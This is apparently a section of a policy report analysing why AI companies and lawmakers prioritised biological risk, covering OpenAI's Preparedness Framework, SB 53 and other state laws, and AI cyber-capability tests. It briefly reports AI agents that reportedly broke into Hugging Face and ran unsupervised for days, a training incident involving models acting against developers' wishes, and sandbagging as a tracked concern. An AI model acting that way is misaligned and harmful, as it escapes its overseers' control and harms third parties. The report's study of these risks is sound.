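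Companies had been treating biology as a leading risk for more than two years before anyone published a large test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Cost does not justify the delay. According to Righetti, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and he thinks the trial should have happened earlier. The trial's result was well below expert forecasts, yet biology remained a priority. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the measurability explanation, in which the priority depends on what the tests find.

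## OpenAI's 2025 rules for choosing which risks to track

Biology kept its place on the companies' lists despite disappointing trial results, but for a long time the companies published very few explanations of why it was there. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all listed capabilities they considered dangerous without explaining how they chose them. He did not fault them for this, because researching every item thoroughly first could have taken years.

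OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April. It sets out five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

### The five criteria

A Tracked Category is an area of capability that OpenAI tests before each major release and prepares safeguards for. The risk it creates must be:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
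- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm"
- severe, meaning that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or that the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new, meaning that the same people could not do the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021
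- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once, or that nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it

These rules are the most direct support so far for the measurability explanation, because in them a major developer states that it tracks only risks it can test. But a risk has to meet all five criteria, so being easy to test is not enough to put it on the list.

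The criterion is also vague about how good a test must be. A strict reading of "closely track" might exclude biology, because models that outscored most virologists on a written exam made no clear difference to how novices performed in a laboratory. But a looser standard would admit many other risks. OpenAI does not explain how its biological tests meet the criterion.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the tracked areas as ones where the company already had "mature evaluations". This is different from being able to build a test, because a neglected risk could be just as testable in principle as biological risk and still have no mature tests. Biological tests were bound to look mature by April 2025, since companies and funders had been paying for them for two years.

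OpenAI relies on automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance. It can follow these with slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, shows how such a threshold works. It is a version of OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, that refuses fewer biology questions and is available only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. The threshold for a High rating is 80%. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0% by counting every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. Astra has the same weights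 but refused three times as many questions, and it scored 63.3% without this adjustment.

With the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. Few companies published anything so exact in 2025, but the model's result on this test still depended on how OpenAI chose to treat refusals.

### Which categories passed

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version split two of these areas and dropped another.

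| Capability | 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked | A distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Long-range autonomy; self-replication | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research | Threat models not yet mature enough |
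| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked, within CBRN | Research | Full study requires classified information; large physical barriers |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

OpenAI has much lighter duties for a Research Category than for a tracked capability. For a tracked capability, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. It must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and it must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards for that level. For a Research Category, it promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

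OpenAI gives some capabilities research status because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks, though they do no direct harm. The second reason presumably explains why OpenAI added "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, has already led to a dispute. The framework calls for protections against a misaligned model when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, safety experts accused the company of omitting these protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating. OpenAI answered that the protections applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

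The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents reportedly operated independently for days. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), this would seem to meet the standard for long-range autonomy. OpenAI had made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which it had classed as not ready for rigorous measurement. The framework sets no score for this capability, so neither side could use one to settle the argument.

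### Persuasion and self-improvement

OpenAI wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks do not. It also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say that persuasion was hard to test. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI still banned the use of its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

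OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion even though it already had tests for it and had used them in 2024 to rate GPT-4o as a "medium" risk. The strongest version of the measurability explanation predicts the opposite.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, rejected OpenAI's argument in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused the company. He pointed to the first framework's Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. It is hard to see how such a model could fail to meet the severity criterion. OpenAI's reasoning fits the models of 2025 better than the future models the thresholds are meant for. OpenAI did not make what might have been a stronger argument, that the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable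 because opinions shift slowly and people can respond.

AI self-improvement stayed on the list even though it is hard to measure. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two signs of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" because the company would see it only after the acceleration had happened.

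The path to severe harm is also indirect. OpenAI is concerned that faster research could produce new dangers before anyone can identify and control them. Persuasion is probably easier to test than self-improvement, since researchers can survey people's opinions before and after they talk to a model. OpenAI's decision therefore makes more sense as a judgement about how much was at stake than about ease of testing.

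### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear and biological weapons could both kill enormous numbers of people, and OpenAI's first framework put them in the same category. If testing explains why biological risk kept its place among the tracked risks, nuclear risk should have lost its place because it was hard to test.

OpenAI wrote, in part, that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". A company cannot easily write an exam on secret knowledge, publish the experts' average score and invite others to check it.

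But OpenAI also cited the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. A chatbot cannot supply either, so nuclear risk might have ranked below biology even if it had been easy to test. The difficulty of testing and the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would each lead to the same decision, so comparing nuclear and biological risk cannot show which explanation is correct.

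Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would have been a better comparison because they do not require the secrets of bomb design. OpenAI called them a related but distinct risk, yet moved both radiological and nuclear weapons to research status without making a separate case for each. Gupta and colleagues later ran a trial of written plans for radiological weapons and found material uplift, so such trials are evidently possible. OpenAI considered radiological risk less severe than nuclear risk, which may be why it received less attention.

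A government can do some of the testing that a company can't. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the NNSA evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks but shares only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information. Anthropic does not publish the results.

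In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had also developed a nuclear classifier with the NNSA and US national laboratories. The classifier distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure does not measure how much Claude could help someone build a bomb.

People with the right clearance can measure nuclear capability, at least to some extent, but they have no result that outsiders can see and a company can put in a public threshold. In biology, civilian scientists could write and take most of the tests, and companies could publish the scores even when they kept the questions private. Measurability therefore explains the priority of biology more convincingly if it means testing in public. However, Anthropic built a nuclear safeguard without a public score, so companies do not always need one before they act.

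### Changes in 2026

The list of tracked capabilities stayed in place for the next year and a half, but OpenAI added other documents alongside it. The most important was the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

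The new document covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is another name for persuasion, which OpenAI had removed a year earlier. The document also defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI treated the four risks very differently. Cyber offence and CBRN weapons each have three tiers with definitions and examples. Loss of control also has three tiers, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeated the argument about classified information almost word for word.

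This difference in detail roughly fits the more modest version of the measurability explanation. The law seems to have determined which risks OpenAI covered, and the state of testing affected how much it could write about each.

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted further changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It gave two main reasons: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Only the second reason came from testing a tracked capability.

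By then, an incident had led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and expand its monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Much of this effort was aimed at models that act against their developers' wishes, a risk that the 2025 framework had mostly left in its research categories and for which OpenAI had no agreed threshold.

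In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the 2025 categories of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Two other uses of measurability

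Karnofsky's paper had proposed five criteria for choosing "tripwires", the capabilities that should trigger demanding safeguards. A tripwire should have a plausible threat model, and the safeguards against it should be hard to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones without an elaborate commitment. The potential damage should be very high, and the capability should be likely to appear fairly soon. The description of the capability should also be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval".

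A limit eval is the hardest relevant test researchers could in principle run within about a year. For biological and chemical weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but researchers would have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky argued that a company should then assume the danger was real and act. Researchers can also use the limit eval as a standard for designing cheaper rule-out tests.

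OpenAI asked whether it could build a test that closely tracks the harm. Karnofsky asked for a description clear enough that someone could design such a test, however expensive to run. His criterion is less likely to favour risks that already have cheap tests.

Karnofsky's list also differs from OpenAI's. Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyber operations, one the automation of AI research, and one persuasion. None concerns nuclear weapons. Four months before OpenAI dropped persuasion, he defined the persuasion tripwire in terms that researchers could measure: a dramatic increase in effect per dollar, for example in the number of people who change their vote.

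The two lists probably differ because OpenAI set a higher bar for severity. Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion, and he accepted some harms whose cost is hard to quantify. OpenAI required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths and grave injuries. However, Karnofsky excluded threats that society could adapt to quickly, such as fraud that banks would get better at detecting after the first incidents. The same reasoning could apply to persuasion, and OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions is similar.

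The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief uses measurability for a different purpose, to compare four ways of setting a threshold for biological risk. A compute threshold, which limits the processing power used in training, is fairly simple to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold states an unacceptable likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people care about most, but nobody can estimate those reliably. An outcome-based threshold depends on how much the model would contribute to a specified scenario, so someone has to write a realistic one. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are a better guide to danger than computing power.

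The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between ease of measurement and relevance. Companies that cared only about ease of measurement would have chosen compute thresholds instead. The Forum was also explaining how to set a biology threshold after all six companies it compared had adopted one, so its reasoning cannot show why they picked biology.

### Anthropic's reasons and the problem of causes

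Anthropic addressed that question in September 2025. It noted that every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, and admitted that this was not an obvious choice for companies that make general-purpose models. It gave two reasons for the choice. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so the possible consequences are unusually severe. Cheaper genetic synthesis, standard kits and widely available laboratory equipment may also have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people.

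Neither reason is about testing. Together they explain why biology might rank above nuclear weapons, since OpenAI thought the material barriers to nuclear weapons were still high. Anthropic described its tests later in the post, but as evidence that models could help an attacker. It added in a footnote that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether they could meaningfully estimate it.

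This counts against the strongest version of the measurability explanation, though not decisively. Anthropic was answering sceptics two years after it had made biology its first priority, and severity is a better argument to give sceptics than the availability of a test. A company influenced by the ease of testing would therefore have had little reason to mention it. Staff may not even have noticed the influence, if biological risk seemed more concrete to them because they had numbers for it.

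OpenAI listed "specific criteria" among the changes in the 2025 version, sixteen months after it began tracking biological risk, so the criteria cannot have caused the original choice to track it. They could have affected the company's decisions in 2025. But the leaders who wrote the criteria also decided which capabilities met them, and they may have had a list in mind before they started writing.

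Published reasons are evidence of what a company was willing to defend and what critics can hold it to, but they do not show what it would have done if biology had been as hard to test as nuclear weapons. Internal records might show that. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models for the company's tracked categories, and the minutes of its discussions could show whether anyone proposed dropping a serious risk because the company had no way to test it.

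## The numbers that legislators wrote into AI laws

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which test results would count as dangerous, but legislators could have made that decision for them. An AI law could name a virology exam and the score at which a company must add safeguards, just as a drink-driving law names a test and a limit. If biological risk took priority in AI policy because researchers could put numbers on it, some of those numbers should appear in the law.

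The main American and European texts contain many numbers, but none is a score on a biological test.

| Text | Training compute, in operations | Developer's yearly revenue | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Biological test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | None | None | None |
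| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10²⁵ | None | None | None | None |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute and revenue determine which models and companies the laws cover. The figures for deaths and damage define how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic under the state laws.

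### The executive order's limit for biological models

The lower limit of 10²³ operations is the only number in the table that is specific to biology. It applied to models trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences. Whether a model came under it depended on the computing and data used in training, not on test performance. A chatbot trained mainly on ordinary text came under the general limit, however well it answered questions about virology. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that both limits were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce issued an official definition.

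The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes, so the biological threshold was low enough to cover quite modest projects.

The order did describe dangerous capabilities in words. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). One example was "substantially" lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, but the order gave no figure for "substantially".

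The reporting rules did cover biological test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team exercises, and developers would then report their results to the government. Until then, developers had to report any exercises they had already run on certain subjects. Help with biological weapons for non-state actors came first on that list, followed by software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer with an alarming result had to disclose it and describe its safety measures, but no result required the developer to withhold the model.

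The order also directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The government therefore gave biology a prominent place in 2023 while it was still arranging for the tests, which fits the view that the priority came before the measurements.

### The EU's measurable tiers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that bring it under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. An annex lists benchmark results among the criteria the Commission should consider, but does not specify a benchmark or a score.

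*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers, which the code requires to be measurable.

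This requirement comes closer than any other in these texts to setting a biological threshold, but the company still chooses what to measure and where each tier begins. The code also applies the requirement to manipulation and loss of control, so it treats measurability as something companies must work towards for every risk, rather than as a criterion for deciding which risks to list.

### Fifty people and a billion dollars

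The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

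The same figures apply to all three. Loss of control therefore has the same legal standing as a biological weapon, although it is much harder to test for. OpenAI's framework at the time tracked only risks that the company considered measurable and left most aspects of loss of control in its research categories. California's legislators evidently did not limit the law to measurable risks.

Legislators changed the numbers as they revised the bill. An earlier version set the threshold for harm at more than 100 deaths or injuries, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, according to a further analysis for the California Legislature. These numbers are judgements about how large a harm, and how large a company, should concern the state, and a virology exam could not settle them.

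*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now has the same compute and revenue limits as California's SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk in *Public Act 104-0538*. The matching numbers in the three states therefore come from one set of choices that spread, so they are not independent findings about where danger begins.

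### Why compute was more convenient than a test score

SB 53's criteria for reviewing its definitions indirectly show why compute and revenue appeal to legislators. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

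Revenue meets these conditions well and compute meets them fairly well, but a biological score meets all of them poorly. The model must exist before anyone can score it. The score can depend on the test's format, as it did for OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and outsiders have trouble checking it if the questions have to stay private.

A test score written into a statute would also become outdated quickly. If a legislature in early 2023 had set its limit at the expert average on public biology tests, the rule would have covered few models when it passed and almost all leading models two years later.

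The governor's expert group on frontier models, whose principles the bill's findings endorse, took a similar view of thresholds in general. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call them "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that policymakers be able to change both the metric and the threshold value. They write that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so they advise policymakers to draw on history, modelling and simulation rather than wait for controlled trials like those that guide medicine.

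Legislators cared about what they could measure, but mainly when deciding whom to regulate. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, so a law that relies on it can miss a dangerous model. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside SB 53 even if it is better at virology than every model the law covers.

### An example under SB 53

Suppose a company called Tern has trained one large model, Plover. The original training run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10²⁵. Under SB 53, both count toward the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes Plover a frontier model. Tern earned $420 million last year and its affiliates earned $130 million. Their combined revenue of $550 million makes Tern a "large frontier developer". Both classifications apply even though nobody has tested Plover on biology.

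Tern must now publish a safety framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them. Tern could base one of these thresholds on biology, for example by promising extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 45% on a virology exam where experts average 22%.

Plover scores 50%. Tern has to add the safeguards, because the law requires it to comply with its own framework. By the time it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. If Tern skips the safeguards, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which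 is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company.

Small changes to the example alter the outcome without changing what Plover can do.

| Change | Consequence under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Tern stops at 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Plover is not a frontier model, so the law does not apply, whatever its virology score |
| Combined revenue is $450 million | Tern publishes basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but needs no framework and no summary of risk tests |
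| Tern's framework sets the threshold at 60% | Tern summarises the result and adds no safeguards |
| Tern raises its threshold from 45% to 60% before release | Tern publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
| Tern's framework has no virology exam | Tern describes whatever other method it uses |

The last three rows show that SB 53 gives legal force to a company's safety promises but leaves much of their content to the company. The bill's findings state that major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, and the legislature built on that practice. The prominence of biology in those frameworks therefore entered the legal system without legislators having to endorse a particular test.

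### The internet baseline in the definition of risk

One clause in SB 53 does resemble an uplift trial. It excludes from the definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is already publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Like most biological tests, it uses what people could find without the model as the baseline.

However, the clause compares information rather than people's performance, which an uplift trial measures. If Plover repeats a published protocol, the exception probably applies. If it diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph, a similar answer may not exist online. SecureBio's virology test leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so a high score suggests that a model can give help the exception would not cover.

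The wording also rules out comparison with other open models, the baseline that Reflection used for Beam. Under California's definition, information that people can get only from other AI models does not count as publicly accessible, so Tern could not use the exception by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

But the law sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Even if everyone accepted Righetti's estimate of how much AI could raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, a court would still have to decide whether the increase was material and whether one developer's model had contributed enough to it.

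### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

Because the laws rely on the frameworks, their effect depends heavily on how exact the frameworks are. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

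One criterion was whether a company gives quantitative thresholds for the capabilities it considers dangerous. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, meaning they barely addressed it. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% on setting quantitative standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past them.

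OpenAI did better than most on quantitative thresholds, but the example that Stelling and colleagues single out is for AI self-improvement, where a fivefold speed-up in progress marks the company's Critical level. One of the most exact thresholds in any framework was therefore for a risk that OpenAI could hardly test in advance, while the thresholds for biology, which had exams and trials, were mostly qualitative. This counts against any version of the measurability explanation in which biology's advantage was that it supported precise rules.

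The assessment also contains some of the clearest evidence for the explanation. Cohere's framework explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because, the company says, studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity" and have few developed empirical methods. Most of the other developers did not explain their exclusions.

These scores need some care, partly because SaferAI counted only what the frameworks themselves contain. Anthropic therefore got no credit for the multipliers of 2.8 and 5 in its system card for Claude Opus 4. There is a case for leaving out such numbers, because California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, while a company can drop a number from its next system card without publishing a justification. Stelling and colleagues also used a deliberately ambitious standard and had to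 make many subjective judgements. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Companies can also remove precise thresholds. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. A company that expects to exceed its own threshold has a reason to prefer a vaguer one, though the sequence does not prove that xAI removed its thresholds because of Grok 4. Laws like SB 53 may strengthen the incentive to be vague, because a court can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise promise.

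The laws have had some effect on companies' numbers. The broader definition of severe harm in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 uses the same figures for deaths and damage as California's SB 53. OpenAI thus took a lower threshold for severity from the law, but the law did not provide a test score that would show when a model could cause such harm.

### Checking whether companies keep their promises

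Even a precise framework is of limited use if nobody checks that the company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Earlier versions of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the late amendments removed this requirement.

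Vague wording makes the problem worse. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. An early example was the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company's framework required.

An office in New York's Department of Financial Services is responsible for implementing the RAISE Act. The amending bill that came before the New York State Senate (2026) in January allows this office to consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could conceivably use that power to ask for particular test results, but the bill does not require it to.

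Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the audits start in 2028. Auditors must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer may not make the auditors' pay depend on what they find. The auditors see the unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

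This is a compliance audit, and it does not require the auditor to run a biological test. Governments pay SecureBio for such tests separately, but none of the laws discussed here makes a developer's duties depend on an independent tester's score.

In Illinois, an auditor could discover that Tern had promised to act at a score of 45% on the virology exam, then ignored Plover's 50%. If Tern had set its threshold at 60%, the auditor could confirm that it had kept its promise, but would have no legal standard for judging whether 60% was too high.

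## Cyber capability tests

California's SB 53 includes both cyberattacks and biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, but hacking is much easier to test. Researchers can instruct a model to break into an isolated computer network built for the test. The model carries out the attack itself, and software records whether it succeeded. Researchers can't test biological risk this way, because volunteers would have to release a virus to show whether a chatbot had helped them.

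Anthropic activated its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI activated its own in July, but OpenAI did not give a model its first High rating for cybersecurity until February 2026. If companies gave priority to the risks they could measure best, cyberattacks should have come before biology.

### Flags and networks

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with deliberate weaknesses. The model has to find a weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. Scoring is automatic because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. Testers need no expert panel and can repeat the task as often as they like.

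The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73% of the time.

These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In each attempt, recent models could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The table combines AISI's results with those collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

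| Model | Date | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
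| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 has two results because OpenAI's system card reports two completions and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. With so few attempts, small differences are weak evidence of a difference in capability. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of completing the network, the later one would complete it at least three more times than the earlier one about 13% of the time. The later version probably was more capable, because it also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

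The zeros are also uncertain. GPT-4o had only a tenth of the token budget, and AISI gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex the full budget in only five attempts each. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about a third of the time.

On the network, Mythos Preview also differed from its competitors in a way that did not show up on shorter tasks. UC Today points out that Mythos Preview scored above 85% on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, much like its competitors.

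For these reasons, cyber tests have better construct validity than any test in biology. However, a simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. AISI's has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

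### High, Critical and no threshold

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since its first framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole cyber operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

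In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High. The model never completed AISI's network. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

Anthropic's policy moved in the opposite direction. The 2025 version named destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

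Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The press was alarmed. Computing, for example, ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments thought they needed independent verification, and AISI was well placed to provide it because it had given earlier models the same tests. Governments could not have checked a claim about biological weapons so directly.

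*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts the two companies' responses that April. GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's definition of High, so OpenAI added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on AISI's network, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

Anthropic restricted the model anyway, giving selected organisations access to its Mythos models through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In July, it issued another version of the policy, still without a cyber threshold. So a company with good tests and an alarming result took costly precautions without writing a numerical or even a verbal threshold into its policy.

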